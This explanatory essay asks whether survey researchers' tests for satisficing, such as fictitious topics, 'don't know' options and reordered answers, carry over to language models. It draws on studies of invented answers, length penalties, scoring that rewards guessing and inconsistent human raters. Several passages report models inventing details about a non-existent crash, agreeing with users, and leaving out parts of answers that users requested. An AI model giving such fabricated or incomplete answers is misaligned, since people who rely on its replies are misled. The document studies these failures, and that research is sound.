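# Satisficing in language model answers: which tests from survey research carry over

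## How people answer survey questions, and how models produce answers

In survey research, satisficing means giving an answer that seems good enough instead of doing the work needed to find the best one. Survey researchers have written about it since the 1980s, because answering a questionnaire takes a good deal of thought and brings people little in return. Tests that may expose it include asking about invented topics and changing the order of answer options. Language models also produce plausible answers without adequate knowledge, but a test designed for tired or bored people may measure something else when given to a model.

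*Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) reports an August 2019 survey that asked adults in Germany whether their opinion of various organizations was mostly positive or mostly negative. The researchers had made up one of the organizations, an "Environmental Court". Of the 643 respondents who had no "don't know" option, 69% rated the court mostly positive, 17% rated it mostly negative, and only 15% skipped the question.

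The closest parallel in models is an answer about an invented event. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked several models where the "Delta Air train crash" took place. Their software had built that name from the names of real events. Gemma 3 12B, a small model Google released in 2025, replied that the crash happened in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

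Survey researchers call the German ratings pseudo-opinions, which are substantive answers about something the respondent does not know. The term also fits the model's reply, at least loosely, but it does not explain how either answer came about. Someone who rated the court may have guessed its purpose from its name, or may have clicked at random to reach the next page. Distinguishing these cases requires some account of what a careful answer would have involved.

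### Four steps to an answer

In the usual account of how people answer survey questions, described by Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, a respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and maps that judgment to one of the answers offered. One of their examples, from American surveys, is whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she is married and does not want any more children. If the only answers offered are yes and no, the respondent must map their judgment to one of those two.

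The respondent first has to work out that the question is about the law rather than what she would do herself, and that it describes a case without medical danger. She also has to find her relevant attitude, which is easy for abortion and much harder for a topic that is new to her.

The respondent next retrieves relevant beliefs, and the question affects which ones come to mind. A question about abortion when the mother's life is in danger would bring up different beliefs than one about abortion to keep a family small. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare retrieval to drawing a sample, because respondents recall only some of their beliefs and the most accessible ones are over-represented. A belief can be accessible because the respondent used it an hour ago, even if it doesn't matter much to her.

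For the judgment they borrow a theory from the psychologist Norman Anderson. The respondent places each belief on a scale, gives it a weight, and combines the results, for instance by averaging:

J = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The variable s is how strongly a belief supports or opposes legal abortion in this case, and w is how much that belief counts. Suppose the scale runs from −3 (against) to +3 (in favour), and three things come to the respondent's mind. She thinks the decision belongs to the woman (s = +3, w = 2). She thinks abortion ends a life (s = −2, w = 3). She remembers a friend who never regretted hers (s = +1, w = 1). The weighted average is (6 − 6 + 1) / 6, or about +0.17, which is barely in favour.

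In the last step, she converts +0.17 to "yes", because the form has no option for a weak yes. She may also edit her answer after considering what she said earlier or what the interviewer might think of her.

People often answer in a less orderly way. A respondent who already holds the view "I'm against abortion" can retrieve it and has almost nothing left to judge. There is also little direct evidence that people go through the steps in sequence, though researchers can show that a change aimed at one step alters the answers. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Bill, a real but obscure bill before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% of respondents favoured it; after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% did. Apparently the inflation questions led some people to think the bill was an anti-inflation measure. When the researchers repeated the experiment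 with another obscure issue and worded the question to make the issue clear, the effect disappeared, as one would expect if the earlier questions had affected how people interpreted the question.

### Stopping short of the best answer

Tourangeau and Rasinski already expected most survey answers to be superficial, because respondents have little interest or time. But the four steps do not explain when a person will bother to carry them out. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) credits satisficing theory with supplying the motives that the cognitive account had neglected.

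The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out that theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), and his review *Survey Research* (1999) gives a fuller version. Optimizing means carrying out all four steps carefully, as the respondent above did when she reached her reluctant "yes".

In weak satisficing, she still goes through every step, but carelessly, and stops at the first acceptable answer. Suppose she first thinks of abortion as ending a life and looks no further. Her average is now −2, so she answers "no", although her beliefs haven't changed. If she had first thought of the woman's decision, she would have answered "yes", and nobody reading the data could have distinguished her from a careful respondent.

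In strong satisficing, the respondent skips retrieval and judgment. She reads just enough of the question to see that it calls for a yes or a no, then looks for a cue in the wording. "Should it be possible" is easy to say yes to. If she finds no cue, she picks arbitrarily. Either way, her answer carries no information about her beliefs on abortion, whereas the weak satisficer's "no" reported one of them. Krosnick treats optimizing and strong satisficing as the two ends of a continuum, with many degrees of carelessness between them.

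The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) recounts that he introduced the notion in 1955 to describe an agent that searches until it finds an alternative that meets its aspiration level, the threshold for an acceptable result. Survey researchers kept the idea of settling for enough, but they measure it as a shortfall from careful answering and also apply the term to strong satisficing, which involves no search.

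Krosnick names three conditions that make satisficing more likely:

- **The task is difficult.** The wording may be hard to interpret or the memories hard to reach, the interviewer may read too fast, or something may distract the respondent.
- **The respondent has less ability.** This covers general skill at complex thinking, but also practice in thinking about the topic and having a judgment ready.
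- **The respondent has less motivation.** Fatigue lowers it, as does the belief that the survey will change nothing. A topic that matters to the respondent should raise it, and so should a liking for thought.

From this he derives several behaviours that survey researchers had known for decades as separate problems. A respondent who wants to save effort can take the first reasonable option in a list, which produces a response-order effect (answers that change with the order of the options). She can agree with a statement whatever it asserts (acquiescence). She can choose a safe answer, such as the midpoint of a scale, the status quo or "don't know". When asked to rate many things on one scale, she can give them all the same rating. She can also choose at random.

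The evidence for the three conditions is uneven, and it is strongest for ability. In several of the studies Krosnick reviews, response-order effects were stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, found something similar in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American interview survey in which some respondents rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child. Better-educated respondents varied their ratings more from one quality to the next (education and the variance of a person's ratings had a correlation of 0.25).

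The evidence on motivation is mixed. An experiment from 1927 found larger order effects as respondents tired, which is consistent with the theory. But parents, who presumably care more than other people about what children should be like, did not vary their ratings more than non-parents did. Krosnick and Howard Schuman also found that order effects were no larger among people who thought a topic unimportant. Either importance matters less than the theory predicts, or these are poor measures of how hard people tried.

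The second possibility raises a problem for the whole approach. Krosnick and Alwin admit they have no clear-cut way to determine whether a respondent is satisficing. They infer it from the answers, and a parent who sincerely considers all 13 qualities extremely important gives the same ratings as one who rates them all that way to avoid effort. "Don't know" is ambiguous too. Krosnick lists it as a way to avoid effort, but it is also the answer a careful respondent should reach when asked about the Environmental Court.

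### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. Software then samples one token (draws it according to these probabilities), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, building the answer one token at a time.

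Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no" and gives them scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it produces "yes" 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, "yes" becomes practically certain. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently on two occasions because of the random draw alone. The draw slightly resembles a respondent picking at random, except that it follows the scoring, which may involve a great deal of computation. Temperature settings vary between studies and even within one. Jung and Gonen, for example, ran Google's Gemini models at temperature 0 and left the openly available models at their default settings.

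The scores come from training, which begins with learning to predict the next token across a very large body of text. After a phrase like "the crash occurred in", a place name usually follows, so a model trained only on prediction tends to supply one. The procedure has no separate step for checking whether there was a crash, though the computation behind the scores may well distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones.

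Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions and answer in a preferred manner. They typically train it first on examples of good replies, then on scores that people or other programs give its own replies, which makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This stage strongly affects how readily a model abstains, meaning that it replies that it does not know or that the question has no answer. When asked about the Delta Air train crash, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name. Jung and Gonen cite earlier research that attributes invented answers partly to training that encourages a model to answer even when it is uncertain. If that is right, a confident reply about a crash that never happened may reflect what scored well in training and need not involve saving effort.

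Many recent models also write reasoning tokens, text that a model produces for itself before its final answer. The model generates these one at a time, like the rest of its output, and each becomes part of the text from which it computes what follows. Longer reasoning therefore means more computation before the answer, and it lets the model write down a consideration and return to it. Of everything in this procedure, reasoning tokens come closest to effort that can vary from one question to the next. Users can often adjust the amount of reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high settings, and at the high setting it mostly reached Jung and Gonen's length limit before giving any answer about their invented terms.

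A chatbot may also search the web before it answers. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps commercial chatbots decline to answer questions about invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. They ran their own tests without search.

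## What satisficing could mean for a language model

A poor answer counts as satisficing only if the respondent was saving effort. Language models give many poor answers, such as the town Gemma named when asked about the invented train crash, but it is much harder to show that a model was saving effort. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) suggests that models also settle for superficial cues, and borrows survey tests to detect this, but models could rely on these cues for reasons unrelated to effort.

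### Krosnick's three conditions

Krosnick expects more satisficing when a task is difficult, and when the respondent has less ability or less motivation. Difficulty matters to a person because a hard question takes more work. A model does almost the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek's 2026 report on one of its open models, states that the model uses 16 billion of its 552 billion main parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token it writes. The computation per token rises by about a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. If the model has to reply with a single token, it therefore does the same amount of computation for an easy question as for an impossible one of the same length.

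Difficulty can still affect how much computation a model does if it writes reasoning tokens before answering. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS 20B tended to write more reasoning on items that took people longer (a correlation of about 0.3). Some developers encourage this. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a training method that penalizes long answers, but reduces the penalty for correct answers to problems the model seldom solves.

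Ability has an obvious counterpart in a model's size and training, but it covers two different things: working out an answer and having learned a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and trained to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and answered 1. They also asked V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

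Spelling out a word helps a model answer questions about its letters, but it doesn't help the model recall a birthday it never learned. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if a model has only been trained to predict text, its error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is that if many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Krosnick's theory concerns respondents who could have done better by trying harder, which a model can't do when it never learned the birthday.

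Motivation is the hardest condition to apply to a language model. Nothing in the procedure for generating text corresponds to fatigue or boredom, and a model gains nothing from finishing a questionnaire sooner. Earlier questions can affect later answers, but only because they are part of the model's input.

Researchers can change a model's behaviour with words that would discourage a person. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave more than 1,300 tasks to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and added various sentences before the tasks. When told that the task was probably too difficult and "there is no point in trying hard", the models gave shorter answers, and another language model, acting as judge, rated the answers lower for effort and overall performance. Promising a $1,000 reward had mixed effects.

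Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they had motivation, without claiming anything about an inner state. But telling a model that trying hard is pointless is close to telling it to write a short answer, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions, whereas a bored respondent cuts corners without anyone suggesting it. The experiment shows that wording affects a model's apparent effort, which is a reason to keep the wording constant when testing for something else.

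### A price on reasoning

The better case for the analogy comes from training. Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers often penalize length while they train a model. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula for the reward:

R = 1 − γℓ if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

Here ℓ is the length of the response in tokens and γ is a small penalty per token. The shortest correct response gets the highest reward.

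DeepSeek's report works out what such a charge should do. In simplified form, let p(ℓ) be the chance that the model solves a problem after ℓ reasoning tokens, and c the charge per token. Training then favours the length that makes p(ℓ) − cℓ as large as possible, which is normally where

p′(ℓ) = c

At that length, one more token raises the chance of success by as much as it adds to the length penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. If another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.73, the gain of 0.03 exceeds the penalty, so training favours continuing. If the next 1,000 would raise it only to 0.735, the gain of 0.005 is smaller than the penalty, so training favours stopping, although the answer could still improve.

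DeepSeek lets users choose how much its model reasons, and it trained the lower settings with a heavier penalty on long reasoning. On one set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the setting from 25 to 100 raised the model's accuracy from 25% to 66%. At the low setting, the model therefore got many problems wrong that it could solve with more reasoning.

This is about as close as a model comes to satisficing. The penalty applied only during training, though, so the model avoids no penalty by stopping early when it answers a user's question. It still has the habit, which saves money for whoever runs the model, whereas a survey respondent who satisfices saves their own effort.

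A badly designed penalty on length can make a model's answers noticeably worse. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a simple penalty on total length cut reasoning by over 56% on average, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell by 3.9% because the model also dropped steps it needed. This resembles weak satisficing. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes something closer to strong satisficing in a model that predicts what a user will search for. Under constant pressure to be brief, the model eventually stopped reasoning before it made predictions, and the predictions were no longer grounded in the information about the user.

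The same report points out that short reasoning is ambiguous. The user's intention may have been obvious, or the model may have guessed a popular search without using the input. Krosnick and Alwin faced the same ambiguity with parents who rated every quality in a child as extremely important.

Long reasoning is ambiguous too, because the model may not be weighing anything further in the extra text. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a small model, Qwen3-4B, at various points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. Its answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries. In the rest, much of the reasoning may have explained an answer the model had already reached.

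### Why a guess can pay

A charge for length does not explain why a model should answer a question when further reasoning would be useless. Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation based on scoring. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's best answer is correct, the expected scores are:

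answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

Answering therefore pays whenever p is above zero. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, beats admitting ignorance.

To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The tester picks a confidence threshold t, states it in the question, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score from answering is now:

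E = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining still earns 0, so answering is better only if E is positive. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

If t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2.) For a model that is 60% confident, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under the usual scoring, the expected score is 0.6, so it should answer. The model has the same knowledge and has done the same amount of reasoning in both cases, so the guess need not reflect saved effort.

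The arithmetic is correct, but how much it explains is less clear. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". But a test score can affect a model's answers only through training or through developers' choices among versions of a model. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers optimize for these scores, but they don't trace any particular invented answer to those scores. The training formula above is more direct evidence of the incentive. It gives 0 to everything except a correct answer, so when a question has a recorded answer, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong guess.

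A follow-up experiment suggests that changing the incentive in the question only partly stops models from answering when they should abstain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each question stated how much credit the model would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as that credit rose. But when the credit was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining every time. They may have been overconfident, or they may have kept answering out of habit despite the new instructions.

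To abstain in the right places, a model also needs some internal measure of its confidence, and at least one model has it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B, when free to abstain, usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When given an explicit threshold, it adjusted, though it gave its own confidence too little weight. A model that only maximized its score under the usual marking would never abstain, so the incentive to guess can't fully explain Gemma's behaviour.

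### Raters who had no opinion

When people supply the scores for post-training, they often do so by choosing between two replies. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments, and then train the language model on the reward model's scores. A rater is in effect answering a survey question, and her answer can be careless. She may be in a hurry, or she may have a nonattitude, which means she expresses an opinion without holding a settled one. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found signs of nonattitudes in people's unstable answers to repeated political questions.

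The effect of careless rating depends on how raters choose. If they choose at random, their errors largely cancel out, and the reward model learns more slowly. If they follow a cue, their errors consistently favor replies with that cue. Suppose raters have a few seconds to compare two replies about the Delta Air train crash, one naming a town and the other doubting that the crash took place. Raters who don't check may prefer the more detailed reply. The language model will then learn to supply details, and when it later invents a town, the cause is the raters' satisficing rather than its own.

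Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such judgments in two datasets of human ratings. In one, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical material twice. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

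They then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the material was identical, and attributed 25 to nonattitudes. That is 57% of cases selected for inconsistency, and a far smaller share of all ratings. The label also depends on their judgment that a routine greeting gives nobody grounds for a preference. This seems reasonable, but a rater who misread the scale would produce the same kind of inconsistency. Inattention alone probably doesn't explain the inconsistency, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

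The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Errors in this dataset do not cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

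There is good evidence that some raters' judgments are unstable, and that this instability changes the labels a developer would get by combining them. Nobody in this work trained a model on the data with and without the unstable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model, and it remains an inference that careless raters lead to careless-looking answers. The inference will also apply to some models more than others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dispensed with conventional reward models in post-training, and developers can mark mathematics answers automatically.

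### Four explanations and their predictions

An unconsidered answer, one that lacks the retrieval or weighing the question calls for, could therefore come about in several ways.

**Saving effort.** The model could have found a better answer with more computation, but training or a user's setting made it stop early.

A model may never have learned a fact and may have no internal signal that the fact is missing. If asked for a person's birthday, it then produces a date because a date fits the question.

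In **trained compliance**, the model's computation registers doubt, but post-training has made the model give the kind of reply that scored well. Usually that means giving an answer, but it can also mean agreeing with the user, a tendency that *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* attributes to training on human feedback. Apparent laziness may also be a form of trained compliance. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models left out parts of an answer that users had explicitly requested, and suggests that training on human feedback may have made the models brief.

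**An artefact of the answer format.** The problem lies in how the researcher obtains the answer. Many studies offer lettered options and measure the probability of each letter as the model's first token. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research that found these probabilities often disagreed with the same model's written answers. A researcher could therefore record an opinion the model would not have expressed.

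These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes only one thing about a question. The predictions below follow from the definitions, and no single study has tested them all.

| Explanation | More reasoning | Harder questions | An offered "don't know" | Reordered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Answers improve where the model is capable of solving the question | More poor answers, because the model leaves more work undone | The model uses it as a shortcut, even on questions it could answer | Early acceptable options gain, but less so with more reasoning |
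| Missing knowledge, no signal | No improvement | More invention as facts get rarer | The model seldom chooses it, and no more often when the fact is missing | Choices shift when the fact is missing, even after long reasoning |
| Trained compliance | Little change, though the reasoning may mention a doubt | More unfounded answers, because doubt rises faster than abstention | The model chooses it often, mainly when it lacks the answer | Little change |
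| Format artefact | Little change while the format stays the same | Problems appear on easy questions too | The result depends on the option's letter or position | Choices follow the letter or position, and the effect fades when the model answers in its own words |

A question can be "harder" because it takes several steps, like counting letters, or because it requires a fact that the model may not have, like an obscure birthday. If a researcher mixes the two, we would expect more bad answers on harder questions whether the model is saving effort or lacks knowledge. It helps to look at questions that a model gets right only some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of reasoning affected accuracy mainly on questions that the Qwen3 models it tested solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. If a model never gets a question right even with long reasoning, it probably isn't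 saving effort on it.

Reordering the options is a weak test on its own because three of the four explanations allow the answers to change. The researcher also has to vary the amount of reasoning or the format. Offering a "don't know" option is a better way to distinguish a model that can't tell when it doesn't know the answer from one that has learned to answer anyway. This test also needs questions that the model can answer, since a compliant model might take the new option as a hint and abstain on everything. Because models draw their tokens at random, a researcher should compare rates over many attempts before interpreting a changed answer.

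Several explanations can also apply to the same reply. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays suggest missing knowledge, since a model that had learned the date would be unlikely to give a different one each time. The prompt gave the model the option of not answering, which is some evidence against trained compliance. But the prompt also required just a day and a month, and a model trained to follow instructions may have followed that requirement. Repeating the question without the required format, and with "I don't know" as an explicit choice, would show whether the model had any signal that it lacked the date.

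## Invented topics and the "don't know" option in surveys of people

An answer to a real question rarely shows whether the respondent knew anything about the topic, and a quiz on the facts doesn't establish whether they have an opinion. Tom Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes* that a free-market conservative who doesn't know the current minimum wage can still hold the opinion that it shouldn't be raised, because he opposes any minimum wage.

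A fictitious item avoids this problem. Researchers invent a law or an organization and ask people what they think of it. Nobody can have learned anything about it, so every substantive answer is a pseudo-opinion, and the only accurate reply is "don't know". Some studies instead ask about real bills that hardly anyone has heard of, but the researcher then has to assume that the people who answered knew nothing about the bill. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, prefer invented bills for this reason.

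The item shows that someone answered without knowledge. It doesn't show why, and most of the disagreement in this literature is about the reason.

### How many people answer

The best-known American studies date from around 1980. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, two real but obscure pieces of legislation, and 26% to 31% offered an opinion. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about an invented "Public Affairs Act", and 33% took a side. In Britain in 2006, Sturgis and Smith had interviewers say that Parliament was considering a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill, neither of which existed there. The first was supported or opposed by 15%, and the second by 11%. In the German survey by Andersen and colleagues, by contrast, up to 86% rated an invented organization.

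An even older figure, 70% for a "Metallic Metals Act", still circulates, but Schuman and Presser looked into it and concluded it was apocryphal.

Much of the variation comes from which answers respondents are offered. The British interviewers showed a card with five options, including "neither support nor oppose", and between a fifth and a quarter of respondents chose it. Sturgis and Smith did not count it as an opinion, because it let people express uncertainty without admitting ignorance. Counting it would raise the British rate to roughly a third, close to the American one. Offering an explicit "don't know" has a similar effect. In one of Bishop's experiments, it reduced pseudo-opinions from around 30% to 10%.

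The name of the invented thing matters at least as much. Andersen's respondents were all asked about the same six invented bodies in the same questionnaire, yet the share who gave an opinion ranged from 40% to 86% across the bodies when the form had no "don't know" option. A rate of pseudo-opinions therefore means little without the wording and answer options that produced it. The presence of an interviewer may matter too, but the studies differ in so many other ways that its effect is hard to isolate.

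### A coin flip or a guess at the meaning

Converse inferred nonattitudes from unstable answers to repeated questions. He thought that people without an opinion choose more or less at random, because they want to do what is expected of them or avoid looking ignorant, and any answer will do. Later writers call this the mental coin flip, and it would be strong satisficing.

Schuman and Presser instead proposed the imputed meaning hypothesis, which holds that people make an educated but wrong guess about what the item refers to, then give their honest view of what they imagined. If someone backed the Monetary Control Act because she thought it was an anti-inflation measure, her only mistake was about its subject. The real Act, as Tom Smith notes, dealt with bank regulation.

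Schuman and Presser found that nearly two thirds of those who gave an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act favoured it, whereas random answers would have split about evenly. People with more confidence in the government were also more likely to support the act. Of 35 people whose interviews they recorded, most made remarks suggesting that they were trying to work out what the question was about.

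Andersen and colleagues find all of this weak. Random choice is only one way to save effort, and a respondent who tends to agree with things, or to pick the milder answer, will produce a lopsided result without imputing any meaning to the topic. Converse had already allowed for random choice with unequal odds. People who answer carelessly might also tend to express confidence in the government. The respondents made their remarks to an interviewer and may have wanted to appear thoughtful.

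At least some respondents were evidently responding to what they took the words to mean. The better evidence for this is that answers varied between items and groups, whereas a coin with a fixed bias should give about the same split on every item and in every group. In Britain, support for the monetary bill outnumbered opposition by two to one, while opinion on the trade bill divided evenly. Labour supporters were significantly more likely than others to back the trade bill. Sturgis and Smith suspect that they connected it with aid and debt relief for poor countries, which was in the news at the time. In the experiment by Tourangeau and Rasinski, questions about inflation more than doubled support for the Monetary Control Bill.

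In the British survey, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give a pseudo-opinion, which also complicates the idea that pseudo-opinions come from a lack of effort. On the trade bill, each step up the scale of interest multiplied the odds of an answer by about 2.5, and the effect was stronger when interviewers had asked about interest first. People who have just said they are interested in politics may feel obliged to have a view. Those who knew more about politics were less likely to give a pseudo-opinion, though this effect was weaker. UnHerd (2021), a British opinion site, described a similar finding by Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green, who asked people whether they had heard of various new political parties, some of them fictitious. They found that paying close attention to politics did not guarantee accurate answers.

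People also feel a duty to be informative outside opinion surveys. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer knowledge questions. Someone unsure of a date could, for instance, name a century instead of a year. When people knew little, an answer vague enough to be safe would have been too vague to be useful. They often gave a more informative answer despite having little confidence in it. People can therefore give unfounded answers because they want to be informative, not because they are lazy.

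### Six invented bodies in Germany

Andersen and colleagues tried to decide between the two explanations by timing people's answers, reasoning that a respondent who works out a meaning should take longer than one who answers at random. They also suspected that earlier research had overstated careful guessing because it relied on interviewers, whom people want to impress, rather than online questionnaires.

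The study surveyed 1,288 people aged 18 to 69 from a commercial online panel, with quotas for age and sex. It asked them to rate 14 organizations as mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight were real, including Greenpeace and the German armed forces, and six were invented. A random half of the sample saw a "don't know" option on every question. The others could skip a question by clicking "continue", but they weren't told this. The table adds up the percentages the study reports for the invented organizations.

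| Invented body | Positive, no "don't know" offered | Negative, no "don't know" offered | Any opinion, no "don't know" offered | Any opinion, "don't know" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 69% | 17% | 86% | 63% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 65% | 13% | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 33% | 33% | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 43% | 22% | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 39% | 20% | 59% | 21% |
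| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 23% | 17% | 40% | 7% |

The contrast between the first and last rows is the most informative result. "Environmental Court" suggests a purpose that most people approve of, and most respondents rated it, the great majority favourably. "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation" gives no hint of what the foundation does, and far fewer people rated it. Those who did were much more evenly divided. When the form offered "don't know", the share rating the foundation fell to 7%, while 63% still rated the court.

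Ratings of the Nuclear Forum split exactly in half. Random answers would produce an even split, but so would sincere answers from people who had guessed the meaning, because nuclear power is controversial in Germany. Schuman and Presser's argument from lopsided answers has the same weakness in reverse, because the split on one item can't show how people arrived at their answers. The differences between items are more informative. Among people who gave a rating, the positive share ranged from 50% for the Nuclear Forum to 83% for the Coastal Aid Agency, and a general habit of saying "positive" would not produce such a range.

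The results so far favour imputed meaning, but the response times are evidence against it. The software recorded how long each person spent on each item, and the average was just under three seconds after Andersen and colleagues removed extreme values. They then made two comparisons. The first compared a person's time on an item with her own average across the invented items, which allows for some people reading or clicking faster than others. The second compared people who were slow on average with people who were fast.

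People were about 1 percentage point less likely to give a pseudo-opinion on an item when they took a second longer than usual to answer it. People who were a second slower on average than others were 3 or 4 points less likely to give one. Offering a "don't know" option reduced the probability far more, by 35 to 39 points.

Andersen and colleagues conclude that people pick up the cue in a name, but quickly and with little thought. Someone sees "environmental", reacts favourably and clicks "positive". If nothing in the name prompts a reaction, they are more likely to give up. Andersen and colleagues classify this as weak satisficing. Their interpretation fits both the differences between names and the short response times. It keeps the central claim of imputed meaning, that a question's content affects the answer, but drops Schuman and Presser's idea that respondents puzzle over an unfamiliar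 act.

The timing evidence is thinner than the evidence from the names, however. Very few people answered slowly: 75% of responses took less than 3.5 seconds and 90% less than 5.25. The relationship may also reverse. The statistical model includes a squared term for a person's average time, so that the part of it concerning speed has the form

−bx + cx²

where x is the person's average time in seconds. This expression falls until x = b/(2c) and rises afterwards. In the simplest version of the model, b is 0.42 and c is 0.04, which puts the turning point at about 5.25 seconds, and the other two versions put it at around 5 and 6. Beyond that point, slower people become more likely to give a pseudo-opinion, as they should if some of them are working out a meaning. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that both explanations could be true, with the careful guessers too rare to measure well.

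Non-answers may also have been slow because half of the respondents saw only "positive" and "negative", so anyone who wanted neither had to realize that they could skip the question. That would take time even if nobody was thinking about environmental courts. If this were the whole explanation, the link between speed and pseudo-opinions should disappear when "don't know" is on the screen. The estimates suggest that the link is weaker there, but they are too imprecise to rule out no difference.

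The sample is another limitation, because panel members receive small payments for completing surveys and may have learned to click through them quickly. The researchers also didn't ask respondents what they thought an Environmental Court was. Andersen and colleagues suggest asking this in future, after telling people that the organizations don't exist. That would test the cue explanation more directly than timing can.

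### How people decide that they do not know

Speed is also an unreliable sign of carelessness because a careful "don't know" often takes little time. Lindsay and Norman (1972), in *Human Information Processing*, ask the reader for Beethoven's telephone number and then for Hemingway's. Most people reject the first question at once because Beethoven died before there were telephones. Hemingway could have had one, yet people still know immediately that they can't supply his number, without searching through all the numbers they remember.

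Donald Norman used such examples to develop a two-step account. A person first judges from the question whether the information exists, whether she is likely to have it, and whether finding it would be worth the effort. This happens quickly and largely without awareness. She goes on to the second step, searching her memory, only if the first is promising. The search can take a while and may still fail. She can therefore answer "don't know" quickly, when the first step gives her no reason to search, or slowly, after a failed search.

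Lindsay and Norman admitted that they could not describe the first step in detail. Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997) supply some of that detail in *Knowing That You Don't Know*. In six experiments, people read short stories and then answered questions as fast as they could. In some conditions, they said "don't know" faster when the story had not mentioned the matter than when it had stated that the matter was unknown. Their speed depended on how familiar the question seemed. A familiar question apparently prompts a search, even when the search can only end in "don't know".

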